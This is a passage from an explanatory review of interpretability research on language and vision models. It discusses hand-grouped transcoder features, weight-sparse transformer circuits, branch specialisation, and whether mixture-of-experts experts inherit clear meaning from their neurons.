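Researchers can also choose the groups themselves. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied models made by Anthropic, their employer. They replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later blocks, and drew a graph of how the active features influence one another on a single prompt. Even after they dropped the less important parts, a graph often had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. To make it readable, they grouped features by hand into "supernodes".

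One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one unit. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same features might belong in different groups. The researchers say that the best grouping depends on the claim they want to make, and that none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

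A supernode's label can fit even if the labels of its members don't. To explain how the model knows which sport Michael Jordan plays, researchers formed a group that included features for other celebrities and a polysemantic feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Suppressing the whole group had a large effect on the prediction "basketball", as expected. The group makes sense on this prompt because the researchers used the prompt to identify which aspect of each feature is relevant.

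The researchers also had a practical reason for grouping features. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The individual features were too specialised to correspond to the idea of "saying 'during'", so the people looking at them had to supply that idea.

Interventions provide some evidence for these groups. When the model added 36 and 59, reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually altered a whole supernode at once and reported the range of layers where this had the largest effect. Their predictions also became much worse many layers later.

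*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* automates the grouping by giving a language model the features' descriptions. On questions about capitals that need an intermediate step, it found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. But features grouped by their descriptions will naturally have descriptions that go together. The underlying graph can also mislead. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which used a toy model whose real workings were known, a transcoder can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output.

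### Training with few connections

Researchers should have less to select and group in a model with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else in the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models had roughly 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. Some of that difference is probably automatic, since a group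 of neurons in an ordinary model has a connection for nearly every possible pair. Gao and colleagues accept that a circuit's size is only a stand-in for how understandable it is.

Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

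The researchers worked through three circuits by hand. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and two neurons. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Anyone who knows what the two neurons respond to and how they connect to the head can work out the closing mark without running the model.

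Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and produces two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. After ten tokens, a nested list averages 2/10 = 0.2 and a simple list 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

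Gao and colleagues found that the whole model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Correctly predicting errors nobody had seen is much stronger evidence for a description of a circuit than showing that removing the circuit harms performance, because nobody selected the circuit for making those errors.

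Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some of the units they examined had other meanings elsewhere in the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several units. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". A more favourable follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

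### Effects and inheritance

The quotation-mark circuit comes closest to supporting inheritance, because what it does can be derived from the descriptions of its two neurons and the connections. The bracket circuit's description made the better prediction, but the circuit supports inheritance less directly because its main steps run through attention rather than MLP neurons. It shows that simple parts can make an understandable whole, but doesn't show that this is true when the parts are neurons.

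The other results don't support inheritance. Li and Subramani's circuits and most of Shilov and colleagues' communities have measurable effects, but nobody derived those effects from what the neurons respond to. The "an" community has a confirmed description, but it could have one even if its individual neurons could not be described. The Michael Jordan supernode is evidence that a group can be understandable even when some of its members aren't understandable alone, although its members are transcoder features rather than neurons, and the researchers chose which ones to group.

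## Parts separated by the architecture: branches and experts

Nobody picks the neurons in a branch or an expert to make it look sensible, because designers fix these boundaries before training.

### Colour in one branch, edges in the other

The image classifier AlexNet has two branches because its designers had to divide it between two graphics cards in 2012. The branches have the same shape and exchange information at only a few layers. In the first layer of the trained network, most neurons in one branch detect edges and stripes regardless of colour, while most neurons in the other detect colours. The designers saw this specialisation in every training run, whatever the starting weights, although the colour detectors could end up in either branch.

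*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes similar cases in InceptionV1. In one layer of 256 neurons, all nine that distinguish colour from black and white are in a single branch of 32. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, each would have a one in eight chance of being in that branch, and the chance for all nine would be below one in 100 million. InceptionV1's branches have different shapes, so this one may suit such neurons better, but that can't explain the division in AlexNet.

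Voss and colleagues suspected a feedback loop. If the early neurons in one branch happened to detect colour slightly more often than those in the other, the later neurons in that branch would learn to use colour, because they can only build on what the early ones provide. Training would then favour early neurons that detect more colour.

A label like "colour" summarises what a branch's neurons detect, so the branch is understandable because its neurons are. This is the simplest form of inheritance, and it applies only to the neurons the label describes. In InceptionV1, "colour versus black and white" describes only nine of the branch's 32 neurons.

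### How a router chooses experts

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every neuron of an MLP block runs on every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the block with many smaller ones, the experts, and its output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where x is the layer's input for one token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives to that expert. The weight is zero for every expert that the router doesn't pick.

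The router multiplies x by a matrix to get a score for each expert, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the router picks two experts, the output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x), and the other two experts never run. (Some models rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1 again.) Without a correction, routers tend to send nearly all inputs to the same few experts, so training usually includes a penalty for uneven use, called a load-balancing loss.

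Routing might reduce superposition because features in different experts can't interfere if only one of those experts runs. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* tested this by adding a router to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. A dense model compressed 20 features into six dimensions, while a mixture-of-experts model had three experts with two dimensions each and ran one expert on each input. The dense model represented ten features and the experts represented eight. Features within one expert still overlapped, but features in different experts didn't interfere.

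Larger toy models had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. Dividing the dimensions among four, ten and then 20 experts lowered the number of features per dimension at each step. The dense model always reconstructed its input slightly more accurately, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The experts reduced superposition partly by representing fewer features.

The paper calls these experts "more monosemantic" only in the sense that their features overlap less. Single neurons could still respond to several features, as in the rotated layer. Finding out whether routing makes individual neurons clearer would require tests on real models.

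### Probing the neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue for inheritance more directly than any other work on this subject. They first compared neurons in six mixture-of-experts models with neurons in six dense ones, using a method called k-sparse probing. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, features of program code, capital letters and digits, and parts of formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept, they did the following:

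1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. For each neuron, find the difference between its average activation on the examples and on the other tokens.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences and train a simple classifier on their activations, using three quarters of the tokens.
4. Measure the classifier's F1 score on the remaining quarter.

The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of true examples that it finds:

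F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If a classifier does well using a single neuron (k = 1), that neuron detects the concept, but if it does well only with k = 32, the information is spread over many neurons.

With a single neuron, the mixture-of-experts models often had nearly perfect scores, while the dense models did much worse. The gap shrank with more neurons. The most informative comparison is between OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, which come from the same family and each have about 7 billion parameters. OLMoE, which uses only about 1 billion of them on any token, scored clearly higher, so its advantage doesn't come from having more parameters. Across models, scores rose as the share of active experts fell. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts per layer, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128.

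Two features of the method could produce at least part of this result.

Herbst and colleagues ran the procedure on each of the 32 layers of OLMo-7B, a dense model, and each of the 1,024 experts of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and reported only the best result for each concept. Even if the two models were equally good, with F1 scores averaging 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 32 would score about 0.80 and the best of 1,024 about 0.86.

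Measured accuracy is also noisier for the experts, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They tested a dense layer's classifier on 1,250 tokens, but an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives one token in 16, or about 78. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, the measured figure is typically off by about one percentage point with 1,250 test tokens and by about 4.5 with 78.

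Both problems get worse as routing gets sparser. Mixtral has 256 experts in total, gpt-oss-20b has 768, OLMoE has 1,024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Ordering the models by sparsity gives almost the same ranking, so the rise in scores could reflect cleaner neurons, a larger pool of candidates, or both.

**Only routed tokens.** The router sorts the tokens before any neuron in an expert runs. An expert might receive 18% of the digits in the sample and 2% of everything else, or 450 digits and 50 other tokens. A classifier that ignored the neurons and always answered "digit" would then have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced sample. Herbst and colleagues don't mention restoring the balance when they describe the filtering, and choosing the best expert would favour experts with unbalanced tokens like these.

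Suppose that the expert contains a neuron that fires on exactly those 450 digits. Within the expert, it is a perfect digit detector. But the expert doesn't run on the other 2,050 digits, so over the whole sample the neuron has a recall of 18% and an F1 of 0.31. Herbst and colleagues filtered the tokens to find out what a neuron represents inside its expert. That is a reasonable question, but a neuron in a dense model has to distinguish digits from all other tokens, so the comparison gives the experts an easier task.

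A straightforward way to check how much these problems matter would be to give the dense models' neurons equally restricted sets of tokens, match the number of candidates, and choose each concept's best neuron on different tokens from those used for the final score. Even then, the test would show only that the best neuron for a concept is clear. With 58 concepts, it covers at most 58 of OLMoE's million or so neurons, too few to show what the typical neuron is like.

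### From clear neurons to labelled experts

Herbst and colleagues reason that an expert as a whole should perform some recognisable task if most of its neurons each represent one concept and the router sends it only a coherent family of inputs. They call this combination "modular monosemanticity".

To test it, they had a language model label every expert in 14 layers of three models. They measured how strongly an expert acted on a token by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the size of its output multiplied by its routing weight. For each expert, they kept the 40 passages where this measure peaked highest. They gave the labelling model 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and it wrote a one-sentence description. The labelling model then had to use the description to pick out ten other passages for that expert when they were mixed with ten for other experts in the same layer.

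Most experts scored above 0.8. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE scored a perfect 1.0 with the label "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers." Other labels concerned chemical suffixes, patent citations and Iranian administrative districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than broad domains such as biology.

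The test passages for an expert all came from its strongest 40, out of about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens each. Another OLMoE expert has a label about the rules of role-playing games, which scored 0.82, and Herbst and colleagues describe the expert as wholly dedicated to such games. But OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on every token, so an average expert handles one token in eight, and far less than an eighth of ordinary text is about role-playing games. They also note that the router mostly sends this expert common words such as "and", "of" and "into". The label describes what the expert does on its strongest passages, but probably not what it does most of the time.

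A wrong description can also score well. One expert scored 0.88 with a label about names and places from non-Western cultures. When the researchers looked closer, the expert seemed to respond to fragments of spelling such as "iy" and "az". These are common in such names, but the expert also fired on part of "GuruFocus", the name of a website.

**Attribution.** Herbst and colleagues next tested whether the labels predict an expert's effects. They took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and wrote 20 prompts for each expert, based only on its label. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They then calculated how much each expert's output directly raised the target's score, and ranked the experts in that layer by this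 amount.

In most cases the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. Ranking in the top eight means little, because only eight experts run on any token and any of them that raises the target's score at all will rank there. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected if it picked experts at random.

The contrast between the two sets of prompts is still good evidence that the labels predict when experts run. It is weaker evidence about the experts' effects, because nobody removed an expert to see whether the model's prediction changed. The test also couldn't reveal an expert's other jobs, since every prompt came from its label, so an expert with ten unrelated jobs would pass if the label named one of them correctly.

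Clear neurons and clear expert labels have so far been found only in the same models, which doesn't show that one leads to the other. The labelling model never saw individual neurons. The main evidence that clear neurons lead to clear experts is that sparser models did better on both tests, and Herbst and colleagues labelled experts in only three models. Sparser routing could cause both effects separately, by giving each neuron fewer kinds of input and each expert a narrower set of tokens.

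One could separate inheritance from the router's contribution within a single layer. If experts inherit clarity from their neurons, those with the clearest neurons should have the most accurate labels, even after allowing for how varied their tokens are. Labelling random groups of 1,024 neurons from a dense model would show how much the router contributes. If these groups also got good labels from their 40 strongest passages, good labels would be little evidence of anything specific to experts.

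### What experts specialise in

Researchers disagreed about specialisation long before Herbst and colleagues proposed task experts. Some saw experts specialising in domains such as biology and code, while others thought routing followed individual words or grammar. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) points out that experts specialise in well-defined clusters when the data is synthetic, but that specialisation is hard to measure in models trained on real text.

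*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that most experts have no single speciality. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. These could be related, such as anatomy and diseases, but superposition favours routing unrelated topics to the same expert, because they interfere less. Load balancing may have a similar effect, because a batch of similar text has to be spread over all the experts, which prevents any one of them from handling a whole domain.

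This argument is a problem for the idea that experts inherit sensible behaviour from their neurons, because it starts from the same theory as the case for clean experts. Routing could reduce the mixing inside neurons while making the expert as a whole a collection of unrelated things.

To test their view, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to predict when the router would choose each expert. They took the 20 features that best identified an expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features should fall into a single cluster if the expert had one coherent domain, and into about 16.6 if they were a random selection. Experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

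The experts are clearly not devoted to single topics, but they are not random collections either. Predicting exactly one cluster is rather strict, because a broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters.

Lasy and colleagues then repeated Herbst and colleagues' labelling procedure under a harder test. The scoring model saw 15 passages in which the router had chosen the expert and 85 in which it hadn't, and the 15 no longer came only from the expert's strongest moments. They compared the results with a simple list of the 100 words that most often went to each expert, and with their own method, RouterInterp, which builds a description from 45 features per expert. These are the average F1 scores:

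| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of frequent words | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues' method did worse than the list of words in OLMoE, where they had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. For 19% of the experts, its labels were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues point out that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The earlier test was easier because it had equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "active" would have scored 0.67, and because its scoring instructions were more lenient.

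The tests also measure different things. Herbst and colleagues' labels describe what an expert does when it acts most strongly, while the harder test concerns when the router chooses it at all. Both results can be right, but a label that fits only the strongest cases describes the whole expert poorly.

RouterInterp's better scores come with longer descriptions. It merges overlapping patterns but lists distinct uses separately, so a description grows as it covers more features. A description that lists many unrelated uses helps a reader less than a short label does, even if it predicts routing better. Lasy and colleagues mention earlier cases of apparently clear specialisation, including experts that favour particular languages and a small set of experts that controls whether a model refuses unsafe requests. They argue that these cases show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, not that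 it does nothing else.

### What the router responds to

Part of the difficulty may come from the router itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that it only multiplies its input by a matrix P. For two tokens with inputs h₁ and h₂, the difference between their scores can't exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs:

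‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar inputs must therefore get similar scores. The reverse doesn't hold, because P can ignore a difference, so two very different inputs may go to the same experts.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in five models. On this account, an expert specialises in biology only if earlier layers have already placed biological text close together. The models do tend to use different experts for different domains, but the choice of expert is less closely connected to meaning for individual texts.

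One test used solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems, and measured which experts processed each solution in three mixture-of-experts models. It compared solutions by the experts that handled 80% of their tokens. When two different models had solved the same problem, their solutions shared about 60% of these experts. Solutions by the same model to different problems overlapped about as much, so the author of a solution affected routing about as much as its content did.

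Routing can also change when a model goes from reading to answering. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost identical sets of experts while the model was reading them. Their routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers had little effect on how well the model predicted prompts, but it hurt predictions much more once the text included answers. An expert that looks dispensable on prompts may therefore be useful when the model answers.

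These results matter to whether experts inherit sensible behaviour from their neurons, because the router selects an expert before any of that expert's neurons run. If an expert receives a coherent set of tokens, the immediate reason is how earlier layers arranged the tokens' activations. The expert's neurons may have shaped that arrangement during training, since all the parts learn together, but clear neurons alone don't give an expert coherent inputs.

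### Domains that cross expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for domains among individual neurons instead of whole experts. They used six models and nine groups of texts: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as both ordinary text and multiple-choice questions, and program code as ordinary text only. A neuron's importance for a group was

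√(Σ(g·a)²) × ‖w‖,

where a is the neuron's activation on a token, g is its expert's routing weight, and w is the list of weights through which the neuron contributes to the expert's output. The sum runs over all the tokens in the group. For each group, they selected the most important 6.25% of the neurons in each layer.

They did this separately for two halves of each group's documents. If the selection depended on the kind of text, samples of the same kind should share many neurons, and samples of different kinds fewer. Random selections would share 6.25%.

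| Model | Overlap, same kind of text | Overlap, different kinds | Experts enriched for a group | Share of its exclusive neurons they hold | Correlation with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 66% | 16% | 16% | 83% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 | 66% | 20% | 14% | 83% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.6 | 66% | 19% | 13% | 83% | 0.57 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 19% | 18% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Qwen1.5 | 58% | 15% | 23% | 66% | 0.37 |
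| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 17% | 72% | 0.64 |

The high overlap might only mean that both samples use the same experts. To check, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap that random selection within each expert would produce, keeping the number of neurons selected from each expert fixed. For example, if 400 of an expert's 1,000 neurons are selected for each sample, about 160 of the 400, or 40%, would be the same by chance. In Qwen3, the expected overlap was 38% and the actual overlap was 66%. In Qwen1.5, the figures were 18% and 58%. So the same neurons within an expert tend to matter for both samples, as well as the same experts.

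The last three columns relate these neurons to experts. A neuron is exclusive to a group if it was selected for that group and no other. An expert is enriched for a group if it holds clearly more than its share of the neurons exclusive to that group. Suppose 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer belong to mathematics, but 30% of those in one expert do. That expert is enriched for mathematics by a factor of three, even though 70% of its exclusive neurons belong to other groups.

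At most about a fifth of the experts were enriched for any one group, and these held most of the group's exclusive neurons. The router also tended to favour experts for the groups they were enriched for. Part of this correlation comes from how a neuron's importance is measured, since it includes the expert's routing weight and grows with the number of tokens the expert receives. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

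These results help to explain the dispute, because mathematics can be concentrated in a small set of experts even though each of those experts handles several domains. However, the groups of texts differ in format as well as subject. When the subject was the same, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions shared only about 35% of their neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. Some of the "mathematics" neurons may therefore respond to the layout of an exam question.

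Zhou and colleagues also measured the neurons' importance, not their meaning. They found that neurons that matter for one domain are often in the same expert as neurons that matter for others. This doesn't show that the neurons are unclear, which would directly contradict Herbst and colleagues, because an expert made of clear neurons could still have several unrelated functions.

Zhou and colleagues used their rankings to decide which neurons to delete. Removing the least important quarter of the neurons in all experts left the models with 91% to 98% of their original performance on average, using the simpler of two ways to combine the rankings. This supports the rankings as a measure of usefulness, but removing whole experts can work better than removing neurons. Qwen3 kept 61% of its performance when they removed half of its neurons this way, and 77% when an existing method removed half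 of its experts whole.

**Changes during training.** If an expert's role came from particular neurons, one would expect the role and those neurons to settle together. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons and whole experts by importance in successive saved versions of OLMoE from its main training. The typical correlation between one version's ranking and the next was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts. In a second model, OpenMoE, it was 0.84 for neurons and 0.92 for experts. The small changes added up, and by the end of main training, the neuron ranking's correlation with the first saved ranking was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

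Some of the difference arises because an expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' importance, so increases in some neurons cancel decreases in others. But neurons also changed rank when the routing hardly changed, and most of the change was a redistribution of importance within experts. An expert may therefore keep its rank while different neurons come to account for most of its importance. It is unknown whether the expert also keeps the same function, because the rankings measure only how much each expert contributes.
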